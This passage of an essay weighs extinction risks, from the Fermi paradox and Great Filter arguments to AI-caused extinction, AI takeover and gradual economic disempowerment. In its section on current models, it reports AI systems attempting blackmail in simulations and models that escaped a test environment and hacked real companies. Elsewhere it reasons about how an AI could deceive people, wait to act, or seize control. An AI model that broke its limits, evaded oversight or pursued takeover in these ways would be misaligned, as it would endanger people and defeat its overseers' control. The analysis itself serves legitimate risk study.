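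The number of hard steps is uncertain too. In Carter's model, the average time for each completed step equals the average time left over at the end. Hanson and colleagues assume that the Earth will support complex life for a total of 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which implies about four steps. Using the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear instead implies about twelve. They settle on six as a cautious middle value. But estimates of the time remaining vary, and *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer future for life on Earth implies proportionally fewer steps. If 1.9 billion years remain, the high end of the range that Mills and colleagues quote, the same method gives a little over two.

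Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest other explanations. The first organisms to make a step may have occupied the available space and kept others from making it later, or changed the environment so that no others could. Or the step may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving.

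One example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago by merging with a bacterium. Biologists had long thought that this kind of merger happened only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the merger had happened twice.

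On this view, humans took so long to appear because the Earth was slow to become suitable, for instance by building up oxygen. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps, and they concede that the five candidates are spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts. But their alternative is testable, and the grabby aliens model depends on hard steps in a way that Kipping's does not.

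In 1998 Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever step or steps stop almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across space. If the steps up to our level were easy, civilisations like ours should be common, and the filter must lie ahead of us. Kipping has argued that intelligence may be almost inevitable on a planet like ours and that aggressive expansion "just doesn't happen for some reason". In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson calls this very bad news about our future. Finding ancient life on Mars that had started there independently would also be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter is more likely to lie ahead.

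Hanson and colleagues estimate that, if grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones that last a million years each, we should expect our galaxy to have ever held another quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. So either we are probably the first civilisation in the Milky Way, or civilisations like ours very rarely expand. They might die out, be unable to expand, or not want to.

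### An empty sky without a catastrophe

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the apparent absence of aliens may need no special explanation. The usual reason to expect aliens is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets where life appears, the share of those where intelligence evolves, the share of those where detectable technology develops, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly.

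Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose nine factors multiply together to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if the factors are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few of the factors can easily be very small at once.

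They then do the same with the real equation. The largest uncertainty is how readily life starts, for which their estimates span some 200 powers of ten. The average result is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. Before considering any observations, they get a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

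Finding nothing at 1,000 nearby stars raises the first of these figures only to 53 per cent. The fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 per cent, and raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 85 per cent. The larger increase is open to the objection about biased samples, though, because if settlers would have prevented us from evolving, we could only have observed an unsettled region.

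The silence of the sky mostly suggests that life is rare, and it is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. When Sandberg and colleagues take the silence into account, their median estimate for how often life arises falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most half.

The conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten, or if the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable also turned out to be extremely uncertain. The range of 200 powers of ten is a very generous judgement, but even a far narrower range would support the same conclusion. Since nobody has yet made life from scratch in a laboratory, it is hard to argue that the true uncertainty is under seven powers of ten.

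### Whether AI could be the Great Filter

Some astronomers still suspect that the filter lies ahead. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI destroys nearly every civilisation before it can settle a second planet. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computing, while space travel is slow and hard, so every civilisation develops superintelligence while a single disaster can still reach everyone. AI-controlled weapons could start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence could release a deadly virus. Garrett suggests that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years once they start sending radio signals. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the galaxy would hold one or two such civilisations at any time, which would explain why radio searches have failed.

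The short lives of civilisations don't explain the absence of probes so well. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century. At that rate there would have been 50 million in the past five billion years, and none of them can have left behind machines that spread. If even one in a million had left an expanding AI, there would have been about 50 waves of expansion.

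A superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would still exist afterwards, which is a problem for Garrett's proposal. If it could run its own power stations and factories, it would be well placed to expand. Garrett remarks that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration", but treats the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as more evidence for the filter. That absence seems to be better evidence against this particular filter. Calamities that leave no successor, such as a nuclear war, an engineered plague or a birth rate that never recovers, fit the absence better, provided they happen before machines can keep themselves running.

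Even those are poor as a complete explanation. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paradox would hardly change if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves. Half a million of Garrett's 50 million civilisations would still be left.

The silence is also little comfort about AI, because we can't infer from it that AI takeovers are rare. If almost no other civilisations have existed, the sky would be empty even if all of them had lost control of their machines. And if the machines expand fast enough, nobody sees them until shortly before they arrive.

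Defenders of an AI filter can reply that the AI is destroyed along with its makers. The nuclear war Garrett describes would destroy both. An AI could also kill everyone while it still needed people to run its chip factories, and then stop working when it ran out of spare parts. This could plausibly happen to one civilisation, but to explain the silence it would have to happen to nearly all of them, and an AI that understood its dependence on people would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed them.

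Another possibility is that machine intelligence has spread and takes no interest in us. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes simulations in which AI comes to dominate the Milky Way in most cases. It explains the silence by suggesting that an AI would probably see an unrelated biological species as neither a threat nor a resource. That might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why the machines would have left the Sun's light and the asteroids' metal unused, unless they need very little.

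Sergey Popov argues in a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant that rational AI would not spread across the galaxy. By Ivliev's account, Popov expects civilisations to hand their largest decisions to AI as they grow too complex for people to manage. The AI would then see no point in expanding if the main motives were prestige and romance. This would explain the empty sky without requiring civilisations to die out. But what is rational depends on the AI's goals, and almost any long-term goal could benefit from more energy and material.

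Ivliev similarly objects that a rational AI would at least want backups. He writes the condition as pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years that a disaster wipes out a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of its survival and c is the cost of sending backups elsewhere. c looks small, since a 10-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. But the inequality leaves out the chance that the backups fail, and the risk that distant copies change over time and come back as rivals. Sagan and Newman thought that advanced civilisations might avoid self-copying probes because the probes are dangerous, and an AI that cared above all about keeping its own goals intact might avoid them too.

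Ivliev proposes that machines would expand quietly. A civilisation could send one small probe a year for 10,000 years to the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. They would have no Dyson swarms and produce little waste heat, so astronomers looking for huge engineering projects would see nothing.

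Quiet probes should still have reached the solar system if anyone nearby had sent them long ago, so this idea doesn't support the AI filter either, and Ivliev doesn't use it that way. He concludes that probably no old civilisation within reach of us ever ran industry in space without help from its home planet. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from doing so. The filter he infers therefore comes before machines can survive on their own, and it could be AI, war, disease or simply the rarity of life.

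Other explanations depend on how all surviving civilisations behave. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that conspicuous species tend to be destroyed, leaving the discreet ones. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so that fast expanders collapse and the rest grow slowly or not at all. Either could be true of many civilisations, but if civilisations are common, a single exception could fill the galaxy, as Hart noted in 1975. These explanations work best if there are only a few civilisations, but that scarcity would already largely explain the empty sky.

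### What the searches have covered

Vidal and colleagues call Hart and Tipler's reasoning flawed because "we have barely searched systematically" for probes or traces of past visits. This objection holds for small or inactive machines, but much less for machines that use most of a galaxy's energy.

A Dyson swarm would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared heat. One survey looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few where one could be using more than 50 per cent. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could have escaped notice. The sample is also small by the standards of Kipping's model, in which one launch per million galaxies is enough for slow waves to fill half the universe. All 100,000 galaxies could lie in a region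 that no wave has reached.

Radio searches cover much less. Astronomers with equipment like ours could detect the Earth's radio leakage from up to about 60 light years away, a range that includes only a few thousand of the galaxy's stars. A deliberate, focused message could be detected from between about 100 and 4,800 light years away, but only by someone in the beam who was listening at the right moment. Garrett notes that large radio telescopes cover only a tiny patch of sky at once, so they would probably miss a handful of civilisations scattered across the galaxy. More recently, astronomers at two sites looked for signals from K2-18b, a planet whose atmosphere may contain a gas that living things produce on Earth, and found no good candidates.

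The solar system is the best place to test the idea of quiet expansion, but people have explored little of it closely enough to do so. Erosion and the movement of the crust destroy most evidence on Earth, and Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that objects left by a civilisation more than four million years ago would be unlikely to be found. The Moon and the asteroids preserve objects far longer. In 2013 Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed searching photographs of the lunar surface for alien objects. Ivliev would also search the asteroids and the stable orbits where a dead probe could drift for a very long time, and he describes such searches as underdeveloped.

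## Extinction caused by a hostile or indifferent AI

An AI might kill everyone on purpose, or it might destroy what people need to survive while pursuing some other goal. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of the deliberate case, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American, describes a team's attempt to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might use. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and didn't count disasters that left survivors. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one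 wouldn't prove it, because there might be scenarios nobody had thought of.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the blasts, fallout and cold even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold.

Disease was harder to dismiss. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying it could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too.

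The last route was deliberate interference with the climate. Ordinary global warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave somewhere to live. Industrial quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and the team called this "a true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis. This route came closest to doing so, but it was also the one that least needed an AI, and the team found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

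Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. They thought extinction was implausible unless someone or something intended it. But Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

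An AI that killed most people while it still relied on them to maintain it would probably shut down before it reached the scattered survivors, so an AI that could kill everyone would probably have much of the industry it needed to spread into space.

Some sceptics think AI is the wrong thing to worry about even in these scenarios. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides risk into a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. On this view, the hazard is the virus or the warhead. AI might lead somebody to make a terrible virus sooner, but if such a virus is possible, somebody might make it anyway. Benthall would therefore spend more on epidemiology and disarmament.

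Those would help whatever one thinks of AI, but the argument leaves out what happens after the initial attack. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) observes that people can learn about a threat and respond to it, and that a catastrophe could cause extinction only if their response fell short. Unlike a virus, a capable AI could look for the people it had missed and change its plans when people changed theirs.

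### Taking control before killing anyone

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND asked the wrong question. It says that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory's main worry is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. After that, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. In the discussion below the article, a defender of this view adds that there would be "no hurry", since the AI might have billions of years.

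This weakens RAND's main obstacle, because isolated groups that are hard to find during a few months of chaos are much easier to find over a century in which nobody can interfere. An AI in control could also forbid the shelters and remote settlements that would otherwise protect people.

Rotterdam is of limited help as an example, though, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German soldiers were already in the country and could carry out further threats. An AI without robots would need people to carry out its threats, and they might refuse or change sides. The Observatory suggests that the AI could hire people, or manipulate the media so well that nobody resisted. As long as the AI needed workers, it would have a reason to keep them alive.

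One commenter objects that the Observatory judges RAND's study by a question it didn't set out to answer, because RAND deliberately limited the study to ways of killing everyone. This seems fair, and RAND has looked at loss of control elsewhere. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on exercises in which participants faced a "robot insurgency". But to judge how likely extinction is, we need to consider both whether an AI could kill everyone and whether it could take control. A takeover would make extinction easier to carry out, but not inevitable. It might even remove one motive, since an AI has less reason to kill people who can't threaten it.

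The Observatory also complains that RAND never explained why a future AI would limit itself to three methods, and says that RAND was trying to predict the mind of something far more intelligent than its researchers. Another commenter replies that the Observatory should then give its own example. The claim that an AI "would think of something" can't be tested and could be made about any goal. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle the matter.

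### Extinction as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute dispute RAND's claim that extinction would have to be intentional. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone while pursuing some other goal.

Their argument starts with training, in which developers adjust an AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals line by line. The AI may therefore end up with goals they didn't intend. Making its goals match the intended ones is known as alignment. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and material, so an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to build more machines. Eventually its industry would compete with people for land, water, air and sunlight, and a superintelligence would win.

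Soares gave one version of this in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*. Living things are a store of fuel, and burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Soares was recalling an old calculation, but the figure is roughly right for land. Burning the biosphere would therefore supply only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and it could be done only once. All the plants on Earth hold about as much chemical energy as the Sun gives off in 40 millionths of a second. The motive to burn them would be strongest at the start, when machines were confined to the Earth and extra energy would speed up everything that followed.

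Waste heat seems a more serious danger. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Ten doublings would raise that heat to about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the machines' industry doubled every year, as NASA's planners hoped a lunar factory would, ten doublings would take a decade. At the pace of Freitas's factory, they would take five centuries. Ground-based solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, so the danger comes mainly from nuclear power or from energy beamed down from space.

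This scenario requires only industrial growth that nobody can stop, whereas RAND's climate scenario required an AI that aimed to kill people and could hide what it was doing. An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving heavy industry into space, and might do so because its own machines would need cooling too. But computers and factories can work at temperatures that would kill crops and people.

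### The price of leaving the Earth alone

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development reply that space is big and that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. The numbers look good for them. The share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The Earth therefore receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that left the Earth this light and captured all the rest would give up, each year, only what the Sun emits in about a seventieth of a second.

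Yudkowsky agrees that Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, but he disagrees that an AI would therefore spare it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's wealth is $77, but he would not send a stranger that amount just because it is trivial to him. He would need a reason to want to. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in a Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth would lose a little energy and gain nothing, unless it cared about something on Earth. An AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

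Sparing the Earth would also take more than letting its sunlight through. A swarm orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does would absorb light and radiate it outwards as heat. If the builders only left a gap for sunlight, the Earth would receive its normal light plus about as much again in infrared, and would warm by roughly 50°C or more. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that the builders would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the planet.

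The Earth contains about half of all the material in the four inner, rocky planets. An AI that wanted rock and metal near the Sun would give up a lot by leaving it intact, although Mercury alone has enough for a swarm. Delay might be an even greater loss. Distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that wanted to settle as many as possible would lose some by starting late. The easiest place to start would be the Earth, where the mines and factories already are. Sparing the Earth would therefore require the greatest sacrifice at the beginning, and the figure of "one part in 2.2 billion" describes the sacrifice only much later.

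Yudkowsky argues that an AI would keep wanting more, unlike the many people who stop working once they are comfortable, because companies train AI to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. If an AI escaped to live quietly in the woods with a small solar panel, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work. He compares this persistence to that of the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but contests every pawn because it is good at steering games towards a win.

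A commenter offers a counterexample from another board game. HexHex, a program that plays Hex, was rewarded in training only for winning. When it is sure to win, it often does so slowly, and its developers found that penalising slow wins either had no effect or made it play worse. So a very capable system need not pursue every possible advantage. This is encouraging if AI systems end up with goals they can finish, like winning a game. But an AI with even one goal that it could always advance further would still have a use for the rest of the sunlight.

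### Trade, violence and a little kindness

People might instead pay for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. To have 30 of each, Freedonia must work for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

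But this argument only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Horses could have gone on doing useful work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed. If a superintelligence could get more from the Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by buying what people made with it, trade wouldn't protect people.

Matthew Barnett thinks the argument that an AI would kill people to take their resources ignores what it could lose by using violence. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it doesn't try because it has little to gain. People would resist an AI that tried to kill them, and other AI systems might stop trusting it. Even small losses of this kind could outweigh what it gained. Barnett's critics respond that a superintelligence far enough ahead could kill everyone before anyone resisted, with no rival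 AI to oppose it. The disagreement is about how quickly one system could become much more powerful than all the others. If many systems of similar strength had to deal with one another, property rights might survive, and people might benefit from them.

Another proposal is that uncertainty might lead an AI to spare humanity. The AI might expect to meet a machine civilisation from elsewhere that would judge how it had treated its makers, or suspect that it was in a simulation meant to test it. If sparing the Earth really meant giving up one part in 2.2 billion, even a tiny chance of either could be reason enough to do so. A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that an alien AI would see humans as partners who could be betrayed. The lack of visible alien civilisations also suggests that such a meeting would be very remote.

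The best reply to Yudkowsky is that an AI might care slightly about people. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has argued this, and the researcher Carl Shulman largely agrees. Arnault never gave a particular stranger $77, but one commenter estimates that he has given about 0.1 per cent of his wealth to charity, which is about two million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Humans are also less like one stranger among billions than Yudkowsky's comparison implies, because they already exist and the AI has to do something with them.

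An AI that cares a little about people may still not keep them alive. If it would use only a small amount of resources to save a person, it won't build an artificial habitat for people after it has taken the Earth apart. It might also care about a distorted version of people and preserve something they would hate to become. Even if things went well, people would probably depend on the machines' goodwill. Machines would then have replaced humanity, and people might live in something like the human zoo Bernal described.

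Yudkowsky is right that an AI having little to lose by sparing humanity doesn't give it a reason to do so. But when it has so little to lose, extinction requires an AI that is almost perfectly indifferent to people, or one that acts early, while sparing them would still mean giving up a lot. Such indifference is a strong assumption about systems that learn from human writing and that people train to be helpful. We don't know whether their concern for people would survive as they became superintelligent.

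### How current models behave

Experiments have shown for some time that AI models will sometimes cause harm to achieve a goal. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes simulations in which essentially every leading model tested would attempt blackmail or corporate espionage. Because the situations were invented, these tests can't show how often models would behave that way in ordinary use.

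Similar incidents happened outside simulations in 2026. Klare (2026) recounts in *How AI Could Kill Us All* that OpenAI had set two of its models to attack secure systems to find their weak points. In July the company revealed that the models had broken out of their closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Headlines later that summer reported that Anthropic's systems had broken into computers at three organisations.

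Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, writes that nobody had asked the models to break into real companies. He says developers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make models good enough at alignment to align their successors.

The summer's events don't establish Klare's conclusion that a superintelligence would have its own aspirations and owe its makers no loyalty. The OpenAI models were already carrying out attacks when they went beyond the limits of the task people had given them. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that training models to solve hard problems produces persistence, but it isn't evidence that the models had lasting aims of their own, much less that they wanted anyone dead.

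There is also reassuring evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, notes that OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work and found no high-severity incidents. Newport thinks the danger comes from a much narrower group of systems that developers give hacking tools and few restrictions, then leave running unsupervised for days. OpenAI's review is useful evidence about models doing ordinary work, but weaker evidence about a future system that knew how to hide what it was doing.

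RAND's four requirements give a rough idea of how far current models are from being able to cause extinction.

| What an AI would need | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No sign of it, though models have broken rules to complete tasks |
| Control over key physical systems | Break-ins at companies' computers, but no control of weapons or heavy industry |
| The ability to deceive or persuade people | Some deception, mostly in simulations |
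| The ability to run without maintainers | None, since people still run the mines, chip factories and power grids |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Software skills are improving fastest, so the lack of robots and self-maintaining factories will probably protect humanity longest.

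### The dispute of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

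Fortune (2026) counts the resignation of an Anthropic researcher as at least the fifth prominent resignation or joint statement over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of these companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, unlike before, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed.

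Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the same week, and warned that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence unless alignment improved. "If that happens then most people could die," Christiano wrote. This differs from Hubinger's forecast, because some 80 million people would be left even if 99 per cent died. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent risk of extinction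 "not unreasonable". Hinton has also described such numbers as wild guesses based on gut feeling, so they are better evidence that informed people are worried than of the size of the danger.

The philosophy paper *AI Survival Stories* reduces the argument for AI-caused extinction to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. People could survive if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful, if they ban the research, if powerful AI has harmless goals, or if they can detect and disable dangerous systems in time.

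Yann LeCun, another pioneer, expects the current approach, at least, to hit a barrier. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said in an April talk that people wrongly think language models are intelligent because the models handle language well. LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Newport also doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are so uneven. The theorems that AI systems have since proved make a barrier to abstract reasoning seem unlikely. A barrier to skilled physical work is still possible, but it would protect people only until someone overcame it.

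Other critics doubted the motives behind the warnings. Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and frightening claims might make its products seem more impressive or bring in regulations that smaller rivals couldn't afford. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". But Coxon had just left the company, and said that executives sounded more frightened in private than in public. The danger could also be real even if the warnings had a financial motive. Marks thinks the companies keep developing AI because they want the revenue and believe that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first.

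In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Newport wanted companies to stop developing the unsupervised, dangerously equipped agents, which he thought would cost them almost no revenue. Two members of Congress introduced a Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to disable a system quickly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances worldwide while keeping today's safe applications available. Vermeer rejected a general halt in 2025, arguing that people value AI's benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger, but still recommended investing in safety research.

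## Gradual replacement through the economy and falling births

Machines could also replace people without attacking anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass on ideas. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI did what its operators asked.

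People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there. Much deliberate control also relies on this dependence. For example, a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

### How institutions could stop needing people

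In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do nearly any mental task would leave them far fewer jobs to move to.

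Companies would hand over decisions to AI because it would be more profitable. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI advisers. The share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't.

Governments have similar reasons to automate. Rulers who need skilled workers and willing soldiers have an incentive to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. AI could bring in the tax revenue, watch the population and operate the weapons, and it wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy for protesters.

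The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources rather than from their citizens' work. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live fairly well but have little say in government, so these countries are better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI by the token (the unit of text that models process), is wrong to list them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, though it also still needs its people to work.

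Culture is harder to measure. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most culture, an idea could thrive even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out a similar personality in other companies' models.

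Problems in the economy, culture or the state can spread to the other two. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Fixing a problem in one system can also shift it to another. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people expect the state to fix the economy, culture to fix the state, and the economy or the state to fix culture, although all three would depend less on people at the same time. But these links could also help people, who start with most of the wealth and all of the votes, and could use either to protect the other.

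### From lost wages to lost land

Wages need not fall at first. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages but reduces workers' share of income whenever

1 < σ < 1/α

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily AI can substitute for labour, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings. If α is a third, the range is 1 to 3. If σ is above the range, more AI lowers wages. The model's best estimate of σ is inside the range, which is good for workers as long as AI remains an imperfect substitute for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become a nearly perfect substitute. In their simplified projection, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task, so rising wages in the next few years wouldn't refute their view.

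They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford basic necessities, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a family's income grows by 2 per cent a year while the price of land grows by 5 per cent. After a century, the family can afford only about a twentieth as much land as before, though entertainment and medicine might be almost free.

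David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that people might live in luxury for a long time before this happened. The conflict would begin once the machine economy had doubled enough times to make something basic scarce. He imagines a government coming to see a family's acre as "criminally decadent", because the same land and power could support millions of digital minds.

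Ownership could prevent this, depending on what people owned. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) concludes that the gains from automation depend on who owns scarce assets as well as who has income. A family that owned farmland and a power supply would be safer than one with a cash allowance that bought less land every year.

Taxes could help too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that pays foreign companies for its AI. If these companies reinvest their untaxed profits in the country, foreigners eventually own almost 70 per cent of its capital. If those profits grow to a quarter of national output, the foreign share reaches about 80 per cent, but taxes bring it down to the low forties. Putting the revenue into a state investment fund also returns some ownership to the country. The foreign owners in this model are people, but companies run by AI could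 accumulate capital in the same way if they kept their profits.

Laws could reserve land and energy for people, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI ownership and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be stopgaps, because countries that gave up growth to protect their citizens would fall behind countries that didn't. *Position* recommends that governments pass such taxes early, while they still need their citizens' support.

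### Industry where nobody lives

Industry in space would make all of this harder to enforce. A factory on an asteroid would have no workers to strike, and no voters or police nearby. Governments could still control it while it needed chips and spare parts from Earth, but not once it could make its own.

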